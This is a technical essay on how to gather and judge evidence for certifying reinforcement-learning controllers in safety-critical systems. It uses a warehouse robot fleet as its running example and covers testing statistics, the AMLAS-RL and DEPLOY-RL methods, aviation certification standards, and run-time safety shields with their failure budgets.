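In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that no feasible amount of testing can establish the failure rates required of flight computers. A computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a 10-hour flight has an average time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

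They apply that verdict only to failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they call ultrareliable. The company's rate of 10⁻⁶ is in their "moderate" range, so its test takes 15 years rather than a million. The verdict does apply to the worst injuries. If one harmful contact in 100 is fatal, the limit on deaths is 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the company would need 300 million hours of testing, or 1,500 fleet-years.

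Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit from the other direction. They asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their model of ignorance, the chance of a further t hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A clean record of any length therefore gives only even odds of another clean period of the same length. After one clean year, the warehouse company could put the probability of five more clean years at 1/6.

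Fixing faults as they appear does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini tracked the debugging of a command and control system. Its average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 time units, but reaching the higher figure took almost 12 times as much testing. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later fixes remove faults that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. With a learned policy, each fix also requires retraining, and testing then has to start over.

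Another idea is to train three policies and take a majority vote. If each erred independently in one decision in a million, a majority would err in only about three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli show that testing can't justify assuming independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million. Engineers could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and, by assuming independence, estimate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Policies trained in the same simulator would presumably also share its omissions.

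These results do not set one numerical limit for all software, because what a company can show depends on the system, the evidence it can collect and how much testing it can afford. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who attributed such a limit to them. There are several ways to get more evidence from the same amount of testing.

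### Counting near misses

Violations of the stopping rule are more frequent than contact, and the company has already derived a limit for them of one per 1,000 missions, assuming that one violation in 10,000 leads to contact. By the rule of three, 3,000 missions without a violation would support that limit, and the fleet completes that many in six hours.

This looks like an escape from the 15 years, but the difficulty has moved into the assumption. To show from experience that at most one violation in 10,000 leads to contact, the company needs 30,000 violations without a contact. At one violation per 1,000 missions, that takes

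30,000 × 1,000 = 30 million missions = 3 million hours

which is the original figure. Near misses save testing only if the company can learn from another source how often they end in injury. It could, for instance, stage thousands of violations with dummies instead of waiting for them.

Near misses are still useful as a warning. If a version violates the stopping rule on one mission in 50, the violations will show up on the first morning. But a fall in near misses is weak evidence that a fleet has become safe. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on a similar trend in "disengagements", when a human driver takes over from an automated car.

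### Simulating rare events

A simulator can run faster than real time. At 1,000 times real speed, 100 computers would complete 3 million vehicle-hours in 30 hours. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that cheap computing has weakened their original argument in this respect, but other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the program that judges each result are correct.

More simulation cannot remove such doubts. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator omits some habit of real packers that makes the true contact rate 100 times the tolerable one. The company's best estimate of the rate is then at least

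0.05 × 100 = 5 times the tolerable rate

after any number of clean simulated hours. The company can lower the estimate only by comparing the simulator with the real floor.

If a simulator is trustworthy, there are better methods than waiting for failures to occur. Estimating a rate to within about 10% takes around 100 events. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot policy that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs. A warehouse fleet operating at its tolerable contact rate would take a billion missions to produce 100 contacts.

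Importance sampling makes the dangerous situations common and then corrects for having done so. Say that on one mission in 100,000 a person steps out just in front of a moving vehicle. Engineers make this happen on every simulated mission, run 10,000 missions, and count 100 contacts. Each contact gets a weight of 1/100,000, because the situation is that much rarer in reality:

(100 / 10,000) × (1 / 100,000) = 1 in 10 million missions

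They have measured the tolerable rate with 10,000 missions instead of a billion. They still need a source for the one-in-100,000 figure, probably recordings of the real floor.

The estimate also covers only the kinds of accident that the engineers thought to sample more often. If they didn't think of forklifts with shiny loads, the experiment will not show that the policy misjudges them. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) states that such an estimate depends on how well the altered sampling covers the rare events, and that someone has to certify that coverage. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that calculating the ideal way to sample requires already knowing the failure probability.

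Within those limits the method can estimate very low rates. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered the internal weights of AI models to make rare behaviour more frequent. They tested the method on more than 300 events, all with independent reference values and some as rare as one in a billion. However, these events come from randomness in the model's own actions, and much of the risk in a warehouse comes from what people do.

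### Searching for failures

A failure search, which engineers also call falsification, gives up on measuring a rate and looks for any mission that goes wrong. For the stopping requirement, a program can record the smallest safety margin during each simulated mission,

d − (0.2v + v²/4)

and then vary the starting positions, the floor's grip and the moment when a person appears, keeping the changes that make the margin smaller. A negative margin is a failure. The search may find it in a few hundred missions even if it would occur only once in a million.

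A failure found this way is solid evidence against the policy if the situation could really happen, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence for the policy. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), common search methods usually cover a limited portion of the possible failures. A search also can't show how often a failure would occur, so the company needs a separate rule for handling the failures it finds. A reasonable rule would be to fix every plausible failure that leads to serious injury, whatever its estimated frequency.

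### Evidence from before the test

The evidence for the warehouse fleet's safety includes simulations, brake tests and an analysis of the shield, as well as its contact record. A Bayesian calculation can combine this evidence, but it usually requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates. Zhao and colleagues think this encourages people to add assumptions they cannot justify. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial description of prior belief. For example, the company might state only that, before the test, it is 80% confident that the contact rate is at most one in 10 million hours, a tenth of the permitted rate. The method then uses the least favourable of the distributions that fit this statement.

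For a test without failures, the least favourable case has two possibilities. Either the fleet only just achieves the better rate ε, or it only just misses the required rate p. With prior confidence θ and n clean hours, the confidence that the fleet meets the requirement is about

θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np))

Setting this to 95% gives the following test lengths for the warehouse:

| Confidence before the test | Clean hours needed | Fleet-years |
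|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 16 |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 8.7 |
| 90% | 0.8 million | 4.2 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

Prior evidence can save a decade, but the last row shows that the conclusion comes from the prior confidence. An assessor should therefore examine that confidence at least as closely as the test.

Past projects are one possible basis for confidence that a new fleet will meet its tolerable rate. Under a simple model that Littlewood and Strigini use, a development method that has succeeded in all n past projects will succeed in the next with a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company with no earlier RL fleets starts at 50%, and one with eight successful fleets starts at 90%. But a fleet counts as successful only if it met its tolerable rate, and finding that out takes many years of records. A simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means is probably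 a better basis, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this too.

Incomplete records can make the calculation misleading. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either allows or overrides a car's plan. The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that the monitor was wrong, and not which error it made, an assessor who tries to be cautious about the missing detail may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The warehouse logs should therefore distinguish needless stops from missed people.

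Salako and Muhammad also describe work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, in which a small fleet runs first and grows as its clean record supports predictions over longer periods. In the warehouse, testing a new version on one vehicle could be the first stage.

### Proving properties of a network

Unlike testing, which only samples situations, a proof can cover every situation in a range. For a neural network, the basic method of proof is to take a range of inputs and calculate a range that must contain every resulting output.

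As a toy example, take a network whose only input is the distance d to an obstacle. It computes

h₁ = max(0, d − 1), h₂ = max(0, d − 0.5), speed = h₂ − h₁

The requirement is a speed of at most 0.8 m/s for every distance between 1 m and 1.4 m. Over that range, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4, and h₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. These bounds show only that the speed is between 0.1 and 0.9 m/s, which doesn't prove the requirement. The true speed is 0.5 m/s throughout the range, but the calculated bounds are wider because they don't account for h₁ and h₂ rising together. Splitting the range at 1.2 m narrows the bounds to between 0.3 and 0.7 m/s in each half, which proves the requirement for every distance in the range.

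Splitting soon requires a lot of computation. The simulated delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained has 48 sensor readings, and halving the range of each one once gives 2⁴⁸ pieces, or about 280 trillion. Practical tools split more selectively, but large networks with many inputs remain difficult to verify. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of life-critical computers is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. The warehouse company could, for example, choose a smaller network with fewer inputs.

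A proof about a single decision also doesn't cover a whole mission. To cover one, analysts need to model the vehicle and its surroundings too, and they often have to simplify both. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to the formal description, not to the real product. If analysts assume in the model that the scanner detects every obstacle, even a correct proof won't show that the vehicle is safe around raised forks that the scanner misses.

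### AMLAS-RL from start to finish

Imrie and colleagues tried to organise all these kinds of evidence into one process. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is an existing framework for components that learn from labelled examples. Their 2025 version, AMLAS-RL, adapts it to reinforcement learning. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the argument for the safety case, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if any stage fails.

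| Stage | Task | In the delivery-vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Allocate safety requirements to the RL component | Three requirements, partly from a hazard study |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate them into a form engineers can build to | No change, since the policy fully controls the vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Write plans for training, internal testing and verification | Random layouts in a simulator |
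| 4. Model learning | Design the reward, train and test candidates | One policy, tested in 1,000 trials |
| 5. Model verification | Have a separate team look for failures | Random trials, difficult starts and a mathematical model |
| 6. Model deployment | Test the policy in the complete system | Not reached |

The main change from AMLAS is in stage 3. An RL agent generates its own data by acting, rather than learning from a collected dataset as an image classifier does, so the team plans how those data will be generated and checks that the simulator is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The verification team writes its plan separately, and the developers do not see it while they build the system, which guards against tuning a policy to pass a known test.

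The simulated vehicle has to reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. It carries 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. The requirements are:

- SR1: reach the destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 60%
- SR2: spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones
- SR3: collide with the obstacle on at most 10% of missions

(SR3 as printed could mean several things. This reading matches the check that the team ran.)

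The developers trained the policy for 500 episodes with DDPG, an algorithm in which one network learns to predict future reward and another learns to choose actions that increase it. Episodes could last up to 500 steps, twice as many as the energy supply allows, to let the agent explore more. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. It also recorded 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour for a model checker, a program that calculates how likely outcomes are in such a model.

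| Measure | 1,000 internal trials | 500 random trials | 250 starts near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided with the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues take both the random trials and the model checker's figures as evidence that the vehicle meets its requirements. Because the results near the obstacle were poor, they advise going back to stage 3 to revise the plans.

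### What the trials establish

The trials do not provide enough evidence that the vehicle meets SR1. It succeeded in 602 of 1,000 trials, which gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 63% for the true success rate. A policy whose true rate is exactly 60% would score 60% or more about half the time, so approving every policy with such a score is close to deciding borderline cases at random. To establish the requirement with 1,000 trials, the vehicle would have needed about 626 successes. If it kept scoring 60.2%, the team would need roughly 160,000 trials.

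SR2 limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the team compared that limit with the average across missions. If 80% of missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and 20% spent 60, the average would be only 16, even though one mission in five spent three times the limit. The team should have counted the missions that exceeded 20 steps. It already had the data to do this, since it recorded the time in unsafe zones for every trial.

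SR3 is on firmer ground. Allowing for chance, 27 collisions in 500 random trials support a collision rate below about 8%. For the starts near the obstacle, the true rate could be as high as 11%, so the requirement remains unproven there. (The internal figure of 7.56% contains a slip of some kind, since 1,000 trials can't include 75.6 collisions.)

The model checker provides less assurance than its name suggests. Its simplified model tracks energy and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones, but not the vehicle's direction, so it cannot distinguish driving toward the obstacle from driving away from it. Because the team estimated the model's probabilities from simulated trials, the 60.4% also has a margin of error, about 1.4 percentage points either way if all 5,000 trials count fully toward the estimate. The printed formulas also appear to swap the outcomes. State 2 means a collision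 and state 3 means reaching the goal, but the formulas require state 2 on at least 60% of missions and state 3 on at most 10%, so a vehicle that usually crashes could pass. The published results suggest that the team calculated what it intended, but an assessor who received these formulas in a safety case should ask to see the code.

The difficult starts were the most useful test, though they are weaker evidence than the verdict implies. With 250 trials, the interval around 57.6% runs from about 51% to 64%, so the drop in success may be chance. Time in unsafe zones rose by half, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the team doesn't report how much it varied. Sending the design back was still right, because the burden is on the developers to show that the vehicle meets its requirements.

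The thresholds are very loose. A vehicle that reaches its goal on 61% of missions and collides on 5% runs out of energy on the remaining third. At ten missions an hour, it would hit something about every two hours. Imrie and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the AMLAS-RL process, which seems sound. Its hidden verification plan found a weakness that the developers' tests had missed. However, the results show that a team can complete five stages carefully and still approve a result that its data do not support, unless it fixes a statistical pass rule in advance, such as requiring the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 60%.

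All the trials ran in the simulator used for training, so they could not reveal differences between the simulator and a real vehicle. The team plans to repeat the work with a physical robot.

### DEPLOY-RL and its deployment contract

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) automate the decision that Imrie and colleagues made by judgement. Their program takes a finished policy and returns "deploy", "do not deploy" or "abstain". If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant. They tested the method on a paper mill simulator and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant.

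Everything depends on a deployment contract, which states four things:

- the mix of conditions the policy must handle, here 70% normal operation and 30% stress such as sensor noise and delays
- the highest acceptable share of failures under those conditions, here 5%
- the accepted risk of a wrong approval, here 10%
- the controller that takes over when the program abstains

A "failure" is a low score on a scale that combines how often the policy broke limits, how bad the worst cases were (measured by CVaR) and how long recovery took. The pass mark is 0.8. If a policy broke limits 10% of the time, had a CVaR of 0.3 and needed a fifth of the episode to recover, it would score

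1 − (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.82

and pass. Broken limits therefore do not always count as a failure.

The program first searches for the boundary between conditions the policy can handle and conditions it can't, and concentrates its simulations near that boundary, especially on conditions that are likely under the contract. This took 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 280 to 320 for two rival methods. A small neural network then predicts the risk from the results.

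That prediction may be too low, so the program corrects it with a conformal bound, a safety margin based on past errors. Jang and colleagues took 500 other policies and ran each under fresh conditions from the contract to see whether it really failed more than 5% of the time. They then measured how far the network had underestimated the danger of each unsafe policy, counting safe policies as zero. They sorted the 500 errors and used the 451st smallest as the margin, so about 90% of the errors were no larger. With a margin of 0.02, the decisions would be:

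| Predicted risk | With the margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | Deploy, because even the cautious figure is below 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | Abstain, because the two figures disagree |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | Do not deploy |

Averaged over both plants, 4.4% of the policies that the program approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival. The program gave a definite answer for 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. Jang and colleagues call this figure coverage, and it counts refusals as well as approvals. Without the option to abstain, false approvals rose to 16.4%.

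False approvals rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the rate at 30% to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only relative to the simulator, and that the method should not replace certification in fields such as aviation.

### What the guarantee covers

The 4.4% is a measurement. The mathematical guarantee is looser and has a different denominator:

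P(the program approves a policy and the policy is unsafe) ≤ 10%

This probability is an average over all the policies someone might submit. Suppose engineers submit 1,000 policies and the program approves 200, of which 100 are unsafe. The guarantee holds, because 100 is 10% of 1,000, yet half the approved policies are unsafe. If only 8% of the submitted policies were unsafe, a program could satisfy the guarantee by approving everything without testing. The measured results are much better than in these cases, but the guarantee alone does not rule such cases out.

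The warehouse company will install a single policy on all 50 vehicles, so it needs a limit on that policy's own contact rate. The guarantee instead describes the approval procedure's record across all the policies it tests, which gives little information about the particular policy that has just passed.

The guarantee also requires the new policy to be typical of the group used for calibration. Jang and colleagues produced their group by training with 18 combinations of settings and many random starting points. If a company trains 20 policies and submits the one with the best score, that policy is not typical, and Jang and colleagues list this kind of selection among the things that break the guarantee.

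In this method, a policy is "safe" if it fails under at most 5% of the contract's conditions. If each condition were a warehouse mission and each failure a contact, 5% would be 500,000 times the tolerable rate of one in 10 million. If the threshold were lowered to the tolerable rate, the rule of three would apply again, because the method requires knowing which calibration policies are truly safe. Showing that one policy is safe would take 30 million missions without a contact, so 500 policies would take 15 billion.

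DEPLOY-RL therefore suits a plant where failures are fairly common and tolerable and a reliable older controller is ready to take over. In the warehouse, it could screen new versions for frequent problems, such as stalling or passing people too closely, before the slower tests begin.

### Risk certificates

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for one frozen policy. It uses PAC-Bayes theory, which puts an upper limit on a predictor's error on new data. The limit is the error measured on the data used to check the predictor, plus an allowance that shrinks with more data and grows the further the predictor has moved from a starting guess fixed beforehand. To reduce the allowance, the method splits the data and uses each part to produce the starting guess for the next.

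Researchers ran trained policies for five simulated walking and running robots for 100 episodes each and calculated certificates at 97.5% confidence. For well-trained policies, the certificates closely tracked the errors in 100 further episodes. Getting useful limits from so few episodes could matter for real robots, where every episode takes time and wears down the hardware.

However, they certify only the error in predicting the policy's discounted reward. A policy could have an excellent certificate because its reward is predictably low, or because its rare accidents hardly affect the total. Applying the same theory to accidents would still require data. With 100 independent episodes and no accidents, the basic PAC-Bayes formula can't certify an accident rate below about 6.5% per episode. Simply counting the accident-free episodes gives an upper bound of 3.6% at the same confidence, which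 in the warehouse would still allow each vehicle one contact every three hours.

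## Using constraints and shields in certification

The warehouse company still has to convince someone outside the company. Certification is a formal finding by an authority or assessor that a system meets the rules that apply to it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build. Certification compares the system with criteria for a whole class of similar systems, and many of those criteria assume that people wrote the controller's rules by hand.

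### What certifiers ask for

Civil aviation has some of the most detailed demands. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, both accept a standard for aircraft software called DO-178C in the US and ED-12C in Europe. The applicant breaks down what the aircraft must do into requirements on each piece of software, then shows that every requirement has corresponding code and a test, and that all the code traces back to a requirement. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it. The amount of work depends on how much harm a failure could do.

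| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Of these, with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from the helicopter and avionics industry, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why a neural network fits this scheme badly. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular numbers in the network. Coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly tests have exercised the code, is also uninformative. A hand-written braking rule has two branches, "brake" and "carry on", and a coverage tool will report if no test triggered braking. But a neural network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

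### What a trained-in constraint is worth

A certifier can give the company little credit for training its policy as a CMDP, with a limit on expected cost. The limit exists only in the training program. The vehicle receives the policy's parameters, which have the same form as those of a policy trained without a limit. The limit also applied to average cost in a simulator, and policies often exceeded it in the comparisons of training methods.

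The constraint is still useful in two ways. The definition of its cost can refer back to a hazard, which documents that the developers were training for the right thing. And if the constraint teaches the policy to propose unsafe actions only rarely, the shield intervenes less often, which greatly affects the evidence the company needs.

### Assuring the learned component

One way to certify a learned controller is to replace line-by-line tracing with evidence about the learning, which EASA calls learning assurance. Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model performs as required on inputs it has not seen. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with design on the way down and testing on the way up. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe learning assurance as a W because it adds a second V for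 collecting data, training the model and checking it. Developers must also quantify how well the model generalises and show that it behaves the same on the small onboard computer as on the powerful one that trained it.

This works best when the data contain right answers. If a network recognises runways in photographs, someone can label the photographs and count its mistakes, but nobody can write down the correct wheel speeds for the 36,000 decisions the warehouse vehicle makes each hour. Precision, one of six properties the FAA expects applicants to specify and demonstrate, is how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output, and an RL policy often has no expected output. Sensitivity, another of the six, is easier to apply to RL. An assessor could check, for instance, that a slightly shorter clear distance never makes the vehicle speed up.

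Regulators have started cautiously. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), and will accept none at level A or B. The FAA has worked through individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network for a level D function, recommending cruising altitudes to pilots, who made every decision. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be acceptable, and the network had to meet the usual standard of rigour.

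A warehouse vehicle that could kill one person would correspond roughly to "hazardous" in aviation, and so to level B. By that standard, its policy uses the wrong kind of learning and is too safety-critical. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos of Delft University of Technology similarly find that, in air transport operations, existing rules give RL no adequate means of compliance, and they propose new certification requirements.

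There is also disagreement about what the evidence should be. The joint European and American standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks it emphasizes the development process too much and the finished model too little. This criticism seems especially apt for RL. An assessor who checked only the training procedure would have passed all of Hamilton and colleagues' agents, including those that had come to depend on their shield.

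### Bounding it with trusted parts

The alternative leaves the policy unassured and assures the components around it. The standards body ASTM sets out this approach for aircraft in F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that developers cannot certify in the traditional way. The vocabulary below comes from the paper *ASTM F3269*, in which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 edition, explain their draft.

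| Part | Task | In the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job, without being trusted | The RL policy |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on what the trusted parts may use | Compares the readings of two scanners |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the vehicle or the policy is misbehaving | Compares the clear distance with the stopping distance |
| Switch | Selects whose command goes through | Sits between the computer and the motors |
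| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | Brakes fully in a straight line |

The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic system then detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Engineers could build and check that system without a model of how the pilot thinks, and the same applies when the controller is a neural network.

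The saving is smaller than it may sound because the trusted parts take on the assurance burden. Nagarajan and colleagues state that these parts need the same assurance level as the function they bound. If a policy failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet level A. This is feasible because they are simple. The company can write the monitor in a few hundred lines and trace each one.

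The draft also contains a coverage rule. Every condition in which the complex function operates must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Suppose the warehouse has a ramp on which full braking would tip a tall load. The monitor works there, but the recovery function doesn't. The company must then develop a gentler recovery for the ramp or keep loaded vehicles off it.

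The requirements say that trusted parts must check unassured data before using them, and the working group debated whether this should apply to the complex function's own output. If a calculation in the policy goes wrong and returns "not a number", the comparison "is this speed above the limit?" is false in most programming languages, so a carelessly written monitor would let the command through. When several monitors recommend different recoveries, designers must set a clear order of priority so that the switch receives only one instruction. They must also prevent rapid switching back and forth, because a vehicle that returned control to its policy as soon as the distance was sufficient might lurch toward a packer in short bursts.

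A recovery function can protect people without saving the machine. One example in the draft is an uncrewed cargo aircraft from the German Aerospace Center that flies over unpopulated land. If it crosses a virtual fence, the system terminates the flight before the aircraft can reach a town. Another example, from an FAA software specialist, is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with the human pilot as a second fallback. The FAA considers it impossible to assure every version of this kind of "learning AI". Including an example in an appendix does not approve it, but it indicates where the drafters expect the method to be used.

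ASTM lists rapid upgrades among the benefits. A developer may improve the complex function after certification with little change to the approval, whereas a policy that was itself certified would need new assurance after every retraining. Hobbs and colleagues go further and say that changing the primary controller doesn't require repeating the verification. This is right if the shield never fails, but real shields can fail, and a new policy may make unsafe proposals more often or in situations where the shield is weak. The warehouse company could therefore keep its evidence about the shield's code after retraining, but it should remeasure how often the shield has to act.

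Hobbs and colleagues themselves warn that run-time assurance does not replace reasonable confidence in the primary controller. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower the level of a machine-learning component merely because it is part of a larger system. If the company wanted a lower level for its policy because a monitor checks it, it would have to justify this in the safety assessment of the whole vehicle.

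### The budget that policy and shield share

With a shield in place, an unsafe command can do harm only if the shield misses it. Suppose the policy issues one unsafe command per 100 vehicle-hours, which equals the limit of one stopping-rule violation per 1,000 missions that the company derived for training. Suppose also that the shield misses one in 10,000. Then

(1 / 100 hours) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 event per million hours

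which uses up the entire tolerable rate. This counts every missed command as a harmful contact. Many would end with nothing worse than a fright, but the company shouldn't take credit for that without separate evidence.

In safety engineering, a demand is an occasion when a safeguard has to act. If the policy holds an unsafe speed for two seconds, it issues 20 unsafe commands, but these should count as one demand because the shield will probably handle them all correctly or all incorrectly.

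By the rule of three, the company needs about 30,000 demands without a miss to support a miss rate of one in 10,000. It can generate these on a test bench by feeding the shield unsafe commands with recorded scanner data. At one command every ten seconds, this takes about three and a half days, compared with 15 fleet-years if the company waits for the policy to produce them.

How much the shield has to achieve depends on the policy.

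| Unsafe commands from the policy | Clean hours that support this rate | Share the shield may miss | Demands without a miss | Bench time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 minutes |
| 1 per 100 hours | 300 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.5 days |
| 1 per hour | 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 11.5 months |

In the last row, the policy has come to rely on the shield and issues an unsafe command every hour. The shield may then miss only one in a million of these commands, and bench testing takes almost a year instead of half a week. The first row instead requires more fleet testing, with about eight weeks of operation without an unsafe command. The middle row requires six hours of fleet time and a few days on the bench. Training with a constraint therefore belongs in the safety case because it makes the shield's reliability practical to demonstrate.

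The figures are slightly optimistic because each rate holds with 95% confidence, so the company can be only 90% confident that both hold. To be 95% confident in both, it needs 97.5% confidence in each, which raises the number of demands needed from 30,000 to about 37,000. It also has to count unsafe commands with something other than the shield, such as a ceiling camera, because the shield doesn't log the ones it misses.

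A worse problem is that staged demands may be easier than real ones. The policy is most likely to err when the scanner data are wrong, and wrong data can mislead the shield as well. Say that one unsafe command in 1,000 comes from a reading that shows an empty aisle where a forklift is standing, and that the shield uses the same reading. It will miss at least one command in 1,000, and the rate of events is

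(1 / 100 hours) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 per 100,000 hours

or ten times the tolerable rate, however well the shield did on the bench. Giving the shield its own scanner reduces this overlap, though dust or shiny wrapping could still mislead both.

### Failures that last

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses the chance of failure on demand only for safeguards that have to act no more than once a year, such as many emergency shutdown valves. A vehicle that runs 4,000 hours a year and issues an unsafe command every 100 hours makes 40 demands a year on its shield, so the company could not rate the shield by misses per demand alone. For such frequent demands, the standard sets limits on dangerous failures per hour and grades them in safety integrity levels (SILs).

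| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The hourly rate matters because some failures persist. Suppose the shield's computer develops a silent fault once in 50,000 hours and then lets every command through. The next unsafe command comes about 100 hours later and causes an event. That makes roughly one event per 50,000 hours, 20 times the tolerable rate, even though the shield passed all 30,000 staged demands when it was working. If the shield tests itself every hour, a fault goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. The chance of a demand in that time is 0.5%, so the rate falls to one event per 10 million hours.

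Momentary misses and lasting faults draw on the same budget. If the company gives half to each, it may accept one miss in 20,000 demands and one event from lasting faults per 2 million hours. Supporting the first figure takes 60,000 demands without a miss. The second figure is within the SIL 2 range. This is in line with the ISO standard for driverless trucks, which requires the system that detects people to meet "performance level d", a grade that covers the same range in a related standard.

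### What an integrity level leaves open

A shield with a high integrity level will very probably do what its specification requires, but the specification may not fit the warehouse. Suppose a SIL 3 shield assumes dry concrete, but the floor is wet 1% of the time, and the shield always intervenes too late when it is wet. The shield then fails on one demand in 100, and the fleet has an event every 10,000 hours, 100 times the tolerable rate, even though no component has broken.

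The car industry addresses this gap in ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the known hazards and discover unknown ones. The standard applies to road vehicles, but the warehouse company could use the same scheme to find which floors, loads and clothing its shield's model leaves out. Its safety case would need evidence both that the model is adequate and that the computer running it is reliable.

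### Filters on military aircraft

US military aircraft have to meet airworthiness criteria drawn from MIL-HDBK-516C, a Defense Department handbook. For each criterion, the handbook gives a standard and a method of compliance, and every programme selects the criteria that apply to its aircraft. The argument for action filters under this handbook is that safety-critical software needs specified and verifiable behaviour. Training a policy with a constraint can't provide this, but putting a filter between the policy and the control surfaces can, because engineers can specify exactly which commands the filter must block and test that it blocks them. The safety requirement then applies to the filter, and the policy only has to meet the requirements for flight performance.

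This applies the ASTM reasoning to a different set of rules and has the same gap. A filter that enforces limits on speed and load protects the airframe, but it won't prevent a collision with another aircraft unless it also receives reliable data about that aircraft's position. Air combat also takes an aircraft close to its limits, where a cautious filter would intervene constantly.

The best-known flights of learned controllers in a full-size fighter took place on the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2022 and 2023, the defence research agency DARPA and the US Air Force tested machine-learning agents on 21 flights, and RL was among the training methods. In September 2023, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported in April 2024 that they never needed to during the dogfights.

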